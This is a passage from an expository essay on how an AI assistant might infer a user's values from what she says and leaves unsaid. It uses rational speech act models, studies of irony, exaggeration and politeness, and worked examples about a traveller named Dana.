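A learner with the same habits would start with better assumptions than the alien. It would assume that people flatter those who have power over them, and that weakness of will is common with money but rare when ordering lunch. It could therefore use a lower q for Dana's paydays than for her lunch orders.

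Language models may already have picked up some of these habits from human writing. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she liked the small classes, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard statistical model favors either explanation. The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condensed these into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. Models restricted to these dimensions predicted people's other choices better than models restricted to ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This suggests that language models have learned a good deal about why people choose things, though not necessarily which of those reasons people would endorse.

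Armstrong expects shared habits to work well only in familiar situations, and less well for people who have greatly altered their own minds or for beings unlike any humans have met. The habits also differ between cultures. Armstrong cites research in which Americans tended to explain behavior by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. So one observer may decide that Dana is extravagant, while another may ask who else depends on her pay.

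## Do people say what a listener needs to know?

Dana asks her assistant for a cheap, direct flight that leaves after nine, and doesn't mention safety. An assistant that expects speakers to name whatever matters most to them will conclude that she cares less about safety than about leaving after nine, and it may book an airline that most people would refuse to fly with. Whether her silence supports that conclusion depends on how reliably people say what a listener needs to know. Psychologists have studied this mostly by having one person describe an object so that another can pick it out.

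### Unnecessary words

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, tested both halves of Grice's rule that speakers should say enough and no more. Ten students told a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, how to move objects such as an apple on a towel. When there were two apples, the students specified which one they meant 98 percent of the time. When there was only one, they still added a description, such as "the apple on the towel," 30 percent of the time.

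Listeners hardly minded the extra words. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the concise instructions about 4.7 and the wordy ones about 4.3. The difference was not significant, but a study with so few raters could easily have missed a mild dislike. In a third experiment, the extra words led to eye movements that suggested confusion. In *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, Davies and Katsos (2013) concluded from their own experiments that people are sensitive to too much information as well as too little. The original researchers replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had never thought people were completely insensitive to either.

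Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, argue that extra words help because words are unreliable. In one example, a listener sees a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin. "The small pin" is enough to identify the last one, but people may disagree about what counts as small, while "blue" is clearer. Their model therefore scores how well each word fits each object instead of calling it true or false. "Small" scores 0.8 for the small pin and 0.2 for the big ones, and a color word scores 0.99 for a pin of that color and 0.01 for any other. A literal listener picks the right pin 48 percent of the time after "small" and 50 percent after "small blue." A speaker who cares a lot about success says "small blue" 79 percent of the time. For the big red pin, adding "big" to "red" makes the listener less accurate, and the speaker adds it only 7 percent of the time.

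These rates exactly match how often people in an earlier experiment added unnecessary color and size words, but Degen and colleagues chose the scores to produce that match. The printed figures also require exponentiating the scores before turning them into probabilities. The paper's formula just divides each score by the total, which gives 67 percent for "small" and 80 percent for "small blue" and strengthens the case for the extra color word. However, the speaker then adds an unnecessary "big" more than half the time, unless the model penalizes longer phrases.

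Better evidence comes from how people's descriptions change with the scene. *When redundancy is useful* cites two experiments on this. In one, speakers added an unnecessary color word 4 percent of the time when the objects were similar and 24 percent when they varied more. In the other, the rates were 9 and 18 percent. The model predicts this pattern, because a color word rules out more objects in a varied scene.

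The amount of detail speakers include also differs between languages. English speakers often say "the red circle" when "the circle" would do, while Spanish speakers add the color less often. *Word Order Predicts Cross-Linguistic Differences* (Wu and Gibson, 2021) examines whether word order explains this. In English the color comes first and can help the listener start looking, while in Spanish the noun may already have identified the object. *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions* (Waldon and Degen, 2021) models a speaker who chooses words one at a time, and treats word meanings as imprecise.

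A learner that treats every word as necessary will infer preferences that people don't have. Suppose there is only one United flight on the screen, and Dana asks for "the morning United flight." Suppose also that people who prefer mornings would include the word "morning" 60 percent of the time. If the learner puts the rate for everyone else at 5 percent, its estimate of the probability that she prefers mornings rises from 50 to 92 percent. If it puts that rate at 30 percent, as with the students and the apple, the estimate rises only to 67 percent. A learner that took its rate from English speakers would also be slightly wrong about Spanish speakers.

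The students succeeded 98 percent of the time when extra words were necessary, but their task made that need easy to notice. They could see both apples, so they could see that "the apple" was ambiguous. When Dana lists what she wants from a flight, she has nothing in front of her that shows what she has left out.

### Overestimating what the listener knows

Dana may also leave something out because she forgets that her listener doesn't know it. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues studied this kind of egocentrism by placing a set of shelves between two people. Some compartments were closed on the speaker's side, so only the listener could see their contents. When the speaker asked for "the small candle," listeners often looked first at an even smaller candle that the speaker could not have known about, and sometimes reached for it. In other experiments, people who read ambiguous sentences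 aloud, trying to convey one of the meanings, overestimated how often their listeners understood.

The shelves are an unusual arrangement, and a first glance is not a final decision. Still, the speakers' overconfidence is a problem for a value learner. If Dana has a bad knee and asks for "a comfortable seat," she may think it's obvious that she needs an aisle seat. A friend who has watched her climb stairs would know. An assistant that reasons about why she didn't say "aisle" will conclude that she has no strong preference, and she won't know it did.

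### Listeners who take words literally

Much of the evidence for rational speech act models comes from reference games, in which one person sends a very short message and another guesses which object it refers to. In the original 2012 study, Frank and Goodman reported that the model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with listeners' guesses (r = 0.99). Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that most of that study's items could not test the theory. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object, and in another 40 percent, no reasoning could identify the intended object. Only about 17 percent allowed a listener to work it out by thinking about the speaker.

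Sikos and colleagues ran three new experiments and compared the model with a literal listener, which uses only what words mean and which objects stand out. The two fitted the data equally well. Participants acting as speakers chose informative words, but those acting as listeners rarely took advantage of that.

One set of results they reprint from an earlier replication is more favorable to pragmatic reasoning than their overall conclusion. Listeners saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. If they heard "green," they could reason that a speaker who meant the square would have said "square," so the green circle was the better guess. The same reasoning favors the green circle after "circle." When other participants guessed what an unknown word referred to, only 12 percent chose the green circle, compared with 30 percent for the green square and 58 percent for the blue circle.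 Combining these figures with each model gives the following chances of choosing the green circle:

| Word | Literal listener | Rational speech act listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| "Circle" | 17% | 24% | 35% |

People chose the green circle more often than either model predicts, so at least some seem to have reasoned about the speaker. But after the word "circle," most chose the object that stood out.

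Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, tested listeners with displays of robots and monsters wearing hats or scarves. In one display, a robot and a green monster both have red hats, and the message is a red hat. The speaker could have sent a picture of a green monster but had no picture of a robot, so the listener should choose the robot. Harder displays required a further step of reasoning. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, which reviews the results, 51 listeners chose correctly 77 percent of the time on the simpler displays and 57 percent on the harder ones. But on each kind of display, a given person tended either to guess or to choose correctly at least three quarters of the time.

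Franke and Degen found that a model that mixed literal and more sophisticated reasoners predicted the data better than one in which everyone reasons as Grice described. The advantage was clearer for listeners than for speakers. Correct answers may overstate how much people reason about speakers, as *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* warns. A wrong answer can also come from a different kind of reasoning. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, some participants took a message about red to mean the only object that was *not* red.

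A value learner is the listener, so the fact that speakers are informative matters more than the fact that human listeners often fail to notice this. But speakers get used to their listeners. If Dana's friends never conclude anything from what she leaves out, she has had no reason to guard against a listener that does. An assistant should be careful with inferences that people in her life would not draw. It could also learn her habits, since some people list every requirement and others never do. If Dana usually specifies the airline, seat and meal, her silence about baggage suggests more than it would from someone who usually types "flight to Boston Friday."

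### Trading truth against relevance

Speakers also trade truth against helpfulness, and the 2023 experiments by Sumers and colleagues measured how much participants did so when acting as mushroom guides for a tourist. In the first experiment, participants chose one of 30 messages, each giving a value for one color or texture. In the second, they saw a single message and used a slider to show whether they would say it or stay silent. Some participants were told to focus on truth or on helping the tourist, and others received neither instruction.

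As before, a higher λ means more weight on helping and less on truth. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of the documentation for a code library of linguistic theories, lists the values that best fit each group:

| Instructions | Choosing a message | Saying it or staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Focus on helping | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In the first experiment, a false message scores 2 points lower on honesty than a true one. With these weights, a speaker prefers the false message when it raises the tourist's expected reward by more than 2(1 − λ)/λ. This threshold is about 1.6 points for people given no instructions, 3.7 for people focusing on truth and 0.4 for people focusing on helping. Mushrooms are worth between −3 and 3 points, so uninstructed speakers said something false only for a fairly large gain in the tourist's expected reward.

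The wording of a request can therefore change what people's answers mean. If an app asks Dana to "describe your preferences accurately," a learner can take her answer more literally than if the app asks her to "help us find the right flight."

In the second experiment, "Spots are +1" may be true, but if the only spotted mushroom in the patch is blue, saying so steers the tourist toward a mushroom worth −1. A guide who cares about the outcome therefore has reason not to mention spots. Her silence depends on the tourist's options as well as on what each feature is worth. Similarly, if all the flights on Dana's screen are equally safe, mentioning safety would not help her assistant choose, however much she cares about it.

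Participants in the first experiment also favored positive statements, so a learner should infer less from the absence of negative statements than from the absence of positive ones.

### What Dana's silence about safety means

Whether Dana mentions safety depends partly on how much she thinks she would lose by not mentioning it. Let V be how bad an unsafe flight would be for her, and b the probability she gives to the assistant's booking one if she says nothing. Let c be the effort of adding another wish, and m the chance that safety comes to mind at all. If she has thought of it, she can speak and pay c, or stay silent and expect to lose b × V. The usual rule for a roughly rational speaker, with β = 1, then gives

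P(mentions safety) = m / (1 + exp(c − b × V)).

Suppose nine in ten travelers care a lot about safety (V = 10) and the rest hardly care (V = 1). The learner hears three wishes, none about safety. The table starts with a learner that expects speakers to be fully informative, then adds one allowance at a time. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

| What the learner assumes | Silent if she cares | Silent if she hardly cares | Chance she cares, after her silence |
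|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking is free, she never forgets, and she expects an unsafe flight half the time (c = 0, m = 1, b = 0.5) | 1% | 38% | 14% |
| Speaking takes effort (c = 2) | 5% | 82% | 34% |
| She also forgets one time in five (m = 0.8) | 24% | 85% | 71% |
| She also assumes the assistant will almost certainly avoid unsafe flights (b = 0.01) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first learner's probability that Dana cares about safety, rather than hardly caring, falls from 90 to 14 percent. The last learner's estimate doesn't change, because under its assumptions people who care about safety are about as likely to leave it out as people who don't. Shared background makes the largest difference. Even with no allowance for effort or forgetting, changing b from 0.5 to 0.01 would raise the final probability from 14 to 90 percent.

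There is good evidence that people leave out what they expect others to take for granted. Degen and colleagues report that when only one banana is in view, speakers never mention its color if it is yellow, sometimes do if it is brown and almost always do if it is blue. Mentioning the obvious can also mislead, since a listener may wonder why the speaker bothered. If Dana had asked for "a cheap, direct flight that won't crash," her assistant might reasonably have wondered whether she was afraid of flying. *Why are you telling me this?* (Rees, Reksnes and Rohde, 2026) reports four studies with 777 people on how and when listeners look for a reason behind a trivial remark.

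The b in the formula is Dana's estimate, and it may be wrong. She may assume that any assistant would avoid an airline with a terrible record, when hers considers only price and departure time. A designer who knows the assistant's limits would be wrong to set b at 0.5 and treat her silence as revealing, because Dana chose what to say based on what she believed about the assistant. Keysar's results suggest that people often overestimate how much listeners understand, and they may do the same with a new kind of assistant.

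Making these allowances has drawbacks. The last learner in the table would also learn nothing from the silence of the one traveler in ten who doesn't care about safety, so it might make her pay extra for a safer airline. And it gets the right answer for Dana only because it started with that answer. A learner that started at even odds would still be at even odds after hearing her three wishes, so it would have to learn from another source that people want to arrive alive. Reading what people write may help less than one would hope, because writers leave out the obvious too.

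The assistant could instead ask Dana whether she would fly with a poorly rated airline to save $50. That removes the need to interpret her silence, but the assistant must know to ask about safety and must trust her answer.

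## Irony, exaggeration and politeness

Even when Dana mentions something that matters to her, she may not mean it literally. After forty minutes at airport security, she messages her assistant, "I just love waiting in line." If the assistant takes this literally, it will get her preference backward and may stop paying for her fast-track pass. Dana is neither lying nor mistaken about what she likes, and she expects the assistant to recognize the irony.

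The truthful-report assumption can still hold in this example if it applies to what Dana means instead of what her words mean, but then the learner first has to work out what she means. Assuming that she is cooperative doesn't solve this problem. In the basic RSA model, a speaker never chooses a false remark, because a literal listener would rule out whatever she wanted to convey. A pragmatic listener who expects such a speaker will also conclude that Dana loves lines.

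Grice thought that when someone blatantly breaks a maxim, listeners look for a further meaning. Kao and Goodman (2015) object in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* that he did not explain how listeners find the right one, or why it would ever be rational to say the opposite of the truth. Their answer builds on an earlier model of exaggeration.

### A kettle for $10,000

Suppose Dana says her new kettle cost $10,000. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) proposes that a speaker like Dana may want to convey the price, her feeling about it, or both. The listener doesn't know which, so he infers her goal and her meaning together.

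Let s be the true price, a whether it annoys her, and g her goal. The literal listener believes the stated price and guesses her feeling from it:

L₀(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if s is the stated price, and 0 otherwise

The speaker cares only whether this listener gets the right idea about the part of the meaning she wants to convey, written g(s, a):

S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(g(s, a) | u) · exp(−cost of u)

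The pragmatic listener then considers every goal she might have had:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) · P(a | s) · Σ P(g) · S₁(u | s, a, g), summed over g

Suppose that a kettle can cost only $50, $500 or $10,000, that Dana is equally likely to want to convey the price or her feeling, and that all three statements are equally easy to make. The first two columns of numbers below are invented, and the last follows from the equations.

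| True price | Chance before she speaks | Chance that this price annoys her | Chance after "It cost $10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| $500 | 19.9% | 80% | 66% |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

If Dana wants to convey the price, she states it correctly. If she wants to convey annoyance, "$10,000" works best, because anyone who believed it would be certain that she was annoyed, so she says it 53 percent of the time, whatever she paid. Since hardly any kettles cost $10,000, the listener concludes that she was probably conveying annoyance about a price of $500 or $50. The listener's probability that she is annoyed rises from 24 to 100 percent.

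Suppose a woman complains that she paid too much for a kettle by saying it cost $10,000. A learner that took her literally would infer that the kettle was worth at least $10,000 to her, since she bought it at that price.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the listener knows about prices. Suppose she is talking about a watch, and the chances of the three prices are 40, 50 and 10 percent. The same statement now leaves a 40 percent chance that she really paid $10,000.

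Kao and colleagues tested their full model on kettles, watches and laptops. They asked some participants how likely various prices were and how likely each price was to annoy the buyer, and used the answers as inputs to the model. They then told 120 other people what a buyer had said he paid and asked what he had actually paid. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with their judgments (r = 0.97), although the researchers had adjusted two of its parameters to fit the data. When they limited the model to speakers whose only goal was to convey the price, it predicted that listeners would interpret every statement literally.

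The model was less accurate about feelings (r = 0.78), but people's judgments of feelings were also less consistent. People thought a buyer who exaggerated a price was more annoyed than one who stated the same price correctly. A learner can therefore infer more about someone's values from an exaggeration than from an accurate statement.

The model also explains why people interpret round numbers loosely. If Dana says she would pay $300 for a flight, she may mean about $300, but if she says $287, she probably means exactly that.

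*Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest exaggeration, which makes a feeling clearer, from dishonest exaggeration, which emphasizes something beyond what is true. The kettle model covers only the honest kind.

### Why irony needs a second kind of feeling

The kettle model cannot explain "I just love waiting in line" if all Dana can convey about her feelings is whether she is pleased or displeased. Anyone who believed her would think she was pleased, so the remark would be a bad way to convey that she wasn't.

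Kao and Goodman solve this by describing feelings with two properties psychologists often use. Valence is whether a feeling is positive or negative, and arousal is how intense it is. People who love lines and people who hate them both feel strongly, so a speaker who wants to convey only the intensity of her feeling can say either "love" or "hate". The listener then works out the valence from what he already knows.

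A simplified example shows the effect. Dana can say that she loves lines, hates them or doesn't mind them. Half the time she wants to convey her attitude, and the other half only how strongly she feels. Of people who love or hate lines, 90 percent feel strongly, compared with 10 percent of people who don't mind them. The table compares a listener who knows how most people feel about lines with one who doesn't.

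| Dana's attitude to lines | Informed listener, before | After "I love waiting in line" | Uninformed listener, before | After "I love waiting in line" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates them | 70% | 85% | 33% | 22% |
| Doesn't mind | 29% | 11% | 33% | 6% |
| Loves them | 1% | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The two listeners hear the same words and make the same assumptions about how Dana talks, but they reach opposite conclusions. The informed listener becomes more confident that she hates lines, because her remark shows that she feels strongly about them.

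To test the full model, Kao and Goodman showed 59 people photographs of sunny, cloudy and stormy views. Someone looking at each view called the weather terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing, and participants judged what she really thought of it. When she called a sunny day terrible, they usually concluded she thought the weather was amazing. The table shows how well several models' predictions correlated with these judgments.

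| Model | Correlation for the weather | For valence | For arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words and uses only the view | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Considers valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Considers valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The second row matters most for learning values. A model that ignored the speaker's words did far better than one that took them literally, because the photograph usually showed what she thought of the weather. The words still helped, especially with valence. In a simulation, for example, the full model interpreted "The weather is ok" as a neutral opinion even on a beautiful day. But a learner has no such photograph of Dana's values, so to recognize her irony it needs other information about what she is likely to want.

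### Kindness, information and reputation

People also soften what they say to spare someone's feelings. If a friend cooks lasagne for Dana and asks how it was, Dana may say it was amazing because she enjoyed it or just to be kind. An assistant that overhears her and adds lasagne to the weekly shopping has assumed that she enjoyed it.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model a speaker who weighs three goals. She wants to inform the listener, to make him feel good, and to look honest or kind herself. Her utility is

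U = ω₁ · ln L₁(s | u) + ω₂ · E[V(s)] + ω₃ · ln L₁(φ | u) − cost of u

Here s is her true opinion, and the first term rewards remarks that reveal it. V(s) is how good the listener would feel if he knew her opinion was s, so the second term rewards remarks that imply praise. In the third term, φ is the balance of honesty and kindness that she wants him to see in her. The ω's are her weights on the three goals.

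In the experiment, 202 people chose what Ann should tell Bob about his poem. They knew how many hearts out of three she thought it deserved, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They could choose "terrible," "bad," "good" or "amazing," with or without "not." When Ann thought the poem deserved no hearts but wanted to be both informative and kind, people favored remarks such as "It wasn't terrible." Such a remark is vague enough to be gentle but hardly counts as praise, and it shows that she cares about both honesty and kindness.

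Only the version with all three goals predicted this preference. It accounted for 97 percent of the variation in people's choices, but a version without kindness accounted for 96 percent. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison that penalizes models that could fit almost any data. There, the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the runner-up.

Politeness makes praise less informative than criticism. Suppose half of all speakers choose whichever of four words, ranging from "terrible" to "amazing," matches their opinion, the other half always say "amazing," and all four opinions are equally common. A listener who hears "amazing" should put the chance that the speaker has the highest opinion at 40 percent, up from 25 percent before hearing the word, while a listener who hears "terrible" can be certain that the speaker has the lowest.

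Criticism isn't always reliable either. According to the model, a speaker who wants to look honest will be harsher than one who is honest. Even when participants were told only to give accurate feedback, they seemed to care about how they looked, since the model fitted their choices best with a large weight on self-presentation. If Dana's assistant asks her for an honest review, she may therefore write a harsher one than she believes is fair, so that she looks honest.

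### Inferring the figure of speech instead of the motive

All of these models need a list of reasons for speaking non-literally, and the list changes with the setting. Annoyance may explain why someone exaggerates a price, but someone who mocks a colleague might want to be funny, to vent, or to see how others react. In *(RSA)²* ("rhetorical-strategy-aware rational speech act"), Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the listener infer which figure of speech the speaker is using without inferring why.

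Each rhetorical strategy r, such as irony, exaggeration or plain literal speech, has a function f that scores how well a meaning m fits a remark u in context c. If someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard, the irony function gives 1 to "terrible" and 0 to "amazing." The literal listener uses this function in place of the ordinary meaning of the words:

L₀(m | c, u, r) ∝ f(c, m, u) · P(m | c)

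The speaker and pragmatic listener follow as usual for each strategy. The listener then averages the results according to how likely each strategy is:

L₁(m | c, u) = Σ L₁(m | c, u, r) · P(r | c, u), summed over r

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that the models based on feelings are a special case of their model. Its predictions were slightly further from people's judgments than the original model's on Kao and colleagues' price data, and slightly closer on the weather data. But for the weather data, they took the probability of irony from participants' ratings of how ironic each remark was, so the model didn't have to infer whether the speaker was being ironic, which is the hardest part for a value learner.

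When the researchers used small language models to estimate these probabilities, the new listener gave too much weight to nonliteral readings of sincere remarks. They tested it on 25 ironic and 25 sincere remarks. A standard RSA listener that started from a language model's own interpretation gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.48 for ironic remarks and 0.95 for sincere ones. The best version of the new listener gave it more than 0.8 for ironic remarks but only 0.77 for sincere ones. On average, the language model had estimated only a 0.55 probability that a sincere remark was literal.

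Uncertainty about whether a speaker is being ironic is a serious problem for learning values. If Dana sincerely says that she loves window seats, and the learner thinks there is a 45 percent chance that she means the opposite, it has learned almost nothing from her statement.

### How well language models recognize it

Larger and newer models are much better at recognizing sarcasm, at least when the evidence is in the text. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) had 59 inexpensive models classify 1,000 short posts about academic research as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcasm, questions or descriptions of procedure. The table shows how much of the sarcasm some of them recognized in 500 posts that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misread.

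| Model | Sarcastic posts recognized |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% |

A model could score perfectly on these posts by labeling every post sarcastic, but the top four models also did very well on another 500 posts divided equally among the five categories. Sarcasm was still the hardest category in that set. On average, the 59 models recognized 52 percent of the sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93 percent of the posts in each other category.

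These posts were unusually clear. Language models wrote them, and Haman kept only those that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all classified the same way. Haman also cites work in which both people and models were unreliable at judging sarcasm. The sarcastic posts usually contained evidence against their own praise. One celebrated a study for raising exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Dana's message about waiting in line contains no such clue.

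Exaggeration was harder for the models tested in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025). The study repeated the kettle experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. The models' interpretations correlated only moderately with people's (0.37 to 0.53), mostly because the models took prices too literally.

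The models had the knowledge needed to match people's interpretations but did not apply it. Their estimates of likely prices correlated with people's at about 0.9, and when the researchers put the models' own estimates into Kao and colleagues' equations, the results correlated with people's interpretations at over 0.9. Showing the models a worked example of the reasoning helped, especially for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. An example that considered only typical prices helped even more.

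*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao) found that language models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key patterns in how people balance being informative against being kind. This doesn't show that the models can tell when someone's praise is only polite.

### Explaining statements away

A learner that can interpret remarks non-literally can make almost anything Dana says fit what it already believes. If it may use any rhetorical function, then for every remark and every set of values, some function makes the remark express those values. This is the speech counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any values fit any behavior. Assuming that Dana is truthful would then rule nothing out, because the learner could always find a reading that makes her remark true.

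Even if the only choices are literal speech and irony, the learner can still infer the opposite of what the speaker prefers. Someone speaking ironically uses the same words as a sincere speaker with the opposite preference, so she is a mirror speaker for that remark.

The danger is greatest if the learner settles on one interpretation of a remark before updating its beliefs. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that Dana prefers spending to saving, and she sincerely says "I love saving" three times. If it takes each remark literally and treats it as 90 percent reliable, its estimate of the chance that she prefers saving rises from 5 to 97 percent. If it instead assumes each time that she is joking, and treats each joke as equally reliable evidence of the opposite, its estimate falls below 0.01 percent. In the second case, the learner uses its original belief to interpret each remark, then counts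 the remark as new evidence for that belief.

A learner that weighs both interpretations together avoids this mistake. In the example about lines, the informed listener thought Dana was probably being ironic, but her remark still raised his estimate of the chance that she loves lines, from 1 to 4 percent. Each remark is 3.3 times as likely from someone who loves lines as from someone who hates them, so after four remarks he would think it more likely that she loves them. This works only if people say such things sincerely more often than ironically, and if the remarks are independent. If "I love waiting in line" is Dana's running joke, he learns little more from hearing it four times than from hearing it once.

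Prior knowledge limits non-literal interpretations best when it comes from somewhere other than the speaker. A listener can check the price of kettles in a shop or look out of a window to see the weather. For values, the learner has to rely on what people generally want, which it can know only by interpreting what other people say and do. That is good enough for airport lines, which few people enjoy. It is much less useful for saving, on which people differ, and least useful for anyone with unusual tastes. If Dana really were the one person in a hundred who loves lines, the informed listener would still be 85 percent sure that she hates them after she said she loves them.

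Tone of voice is limited evidence of irony. *Irony*, an overview of research on the subject, cites arguments by Salvatore Attardo and colleagues, and by Gregory Bryant and Jean Fox Tree, that there is no identifiable ironic tone. In their view, speakers mark irony only by some contrast, for instance with the context. A flat voice may therefore suggest irony from someone who is usually lively but not from someone who always sounds flat, so a learner would need to know how Dana normally talks. If Dana sends a text message, the learner has no voice to interpret.

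The knowledge Dana shares with her listener is more useful. When she is being ironic, she wants him to realize that her remark is literally false, unlike a liar, so she has reason to be ironic only when she thinks he can tell. If she tells a brand-new assistant that she loves long layovers, it should probably believe her, since she has no reason to think it knows otherwise. If she says the same to a friend who has heard her complain about layovers for years, she may well be joking. An assistant that reads their messages later needs to consider what the friend knew, and that Dana may have overestimated how obvious her joke was.

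When two interpretations would lead to different actions, the assistant can ask, "Should I keep your fast-track pass?" Asking won't expose a complete mirror speaker, but someone who is only being ironic wants to be understood, and will usually give a straight answer once she sees that she hasn't been. If Dana replies with more irony, such as "No, I'd hate to miss the line," the assistant may have to ask again.

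## Telling a speaker's false beliefs from their preferences

Dana gets into her self-driving car and says, "Take the motorway." She thinks it is faster than the coast road. It usually is, but today roadworks have made it fifteen minutes slower, and the car has this information. Dana is speaking sincerely and literally, and trying to tell the car something useful. The car could still wrongly infer that she likes motorways, when all she wants is to arrive early.

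### Wanting the road and wanting to arrive

People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means to something else. If Dana enjoys motorway driving, the car should take the motorway even though it is slower than the coast road, but if she wants the motorway only because she thinks it will save time, the coast road would serve her better. Her reason also matters on later trips, when the fastest route may be a road she has never mentioned.

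The assumptions about speakers in earlier sections do not settle which it is. "I want to take the motorway" would be true in either case, since people say they want the means as well as the end. Assuming that Dana is cooperative doesn't help either if the learner also assumes that she knows the facts. In the CLIPS system, for example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a person who knows her goal and what each action costs. A learner built on this model would look for a goal that the motorway actually serves.

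Let w be how much Dana values arriving early, b the probability she gives to the motorway being faster, and m how much she likes the motorway for itself. The motorway is then worth m + w·b to her and the coast road w·(1 − b), so her expected gain from choosing the motorway is

m + w(2b − 1).

Someone who loves motorways and doesn't care about time (m = 1, w = 0) has a gain of 1. So does someone who cares only about time and is sure the motorway is faster (m = 0, w = 1, b = 1), and so does someone who wants to arrive late and is sure the motorway is slower (m = 0, w = −1, b = 0). All three will ask for the motorway equally often. As with Alice's poker hand, opposite values combined with opposite beliefs can lead a rational person to the same choice.

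### Inferring beliefs and values together

The learner can avoid assuming that Dana knows the facts by treating her beliefs as another unknown:

P(R, b | u, c) ∝ S(u | R, b, c) · P(b | c) · P(R)

Here R consists of m and w, and the speaker model S depends on what Dana expects to happen, whether or not she is right. The term P(b | c) is the probability that she holds belief b in situation c, given what she could have seen or heard.

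For the two roads, the usual rule for a roughly rational speaker gives

S("motorway" | m, w, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + w(2b − 1)))).

With β = ln 9, Dana asks for the motorway 90 percent of the time when her expected gain is 1 and 10 percent of the time when it is −1. Suppose the car's prior probabilities, which are invented for this example, are 80 percent that she cares only about time and 50 percent that she has heard about the roadworks.

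| Dana wants | She thinks the motorway is | At the start | After "Take the motorway" | After "because I'm late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To arrive early | Faster | 40% | 62.1% | 94.2% |
| To arrive early | Slower | 40% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| To drive on the motorway | Faster | 10% | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| To drive on the motorway | Slower | 10% | 15.5% | 2.4% |

From the request alone, the car estimates a 69 percent chance that she wants to arrive early. A learner given the same request and the same initial assumptions about her values, but which assumed she knew about the roadworks, would estimate 31 percent. Under that assumption, only a preference for motorways or a mistake could explain her request.

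For the last column, the car assumes that Dana would add "because I'm late" half the time if she wanted to arrive early and thought the motorway was faster, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Being late is a reason to take the motorway only if the motorway is quick, so her reason reveals her belief as well as her goal. The chance that she is mistaken about the roads rises from 78 to 97 percent. Her reason also suggests that the request applies only while she is in a hurry.

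### What else separates a belief from a taste

If Dana gives no reason for her request, the car can consider what she has had a chance to find out. If she has just walked past a sign about the roadworks, the car might estimate a 90 percent chance that she knows about them. Given her request, the chance that she likes motorways for themselves would then be 56 percent. If she has been out of the country all month and the car estimates only a 5 percent chance that she knows, the chance that she likes motorways for themselves would be 21 percent.

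The car can also tell Dana about the roadworks and see what she does. She should switch to the coast road if she only wanted to arrive early, but keep to the motorway if she likes it. If she keeps to the motorway, and the car assumes that she believed it about the roadworks, the chance that she likes motorways rises to 80 percent. But she may trust her own experience more than the car's map. If she would doubt the correction half the time, keeping to the motorway raises the chance only to 47 percent. The test also assumes that people act on their values once they know the facts, but they sometimes make reasoning mistakes that they later recognize.

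Her choices on other days help in the same way. If she always takes whichever road is faster according to the traffic report, she probably cares about time. Days when both roads take equally long are even more useful, because then w doesn't matter and only m can explain a steady preference for one road.

### How people make this inference

People routinely judge one another's beliefs and desires together, and several experiments test whether a model like this one matches their judgments. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that infers a person's tastes, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation from their route to lunch. In one example, a man takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe and passes a closed noodle shop on the way. He may have been avoiding a donut store on the shorter route, or he may have wanted noodles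 and not known that the shop was closed.

Under the model, if the man did not think the noodle shop was open, his route is not evidence of how much he likes noodles. Similarly, if Dana has never heard of a new tunnel, the car should not conclude from her requests that she dislikes tunnels.

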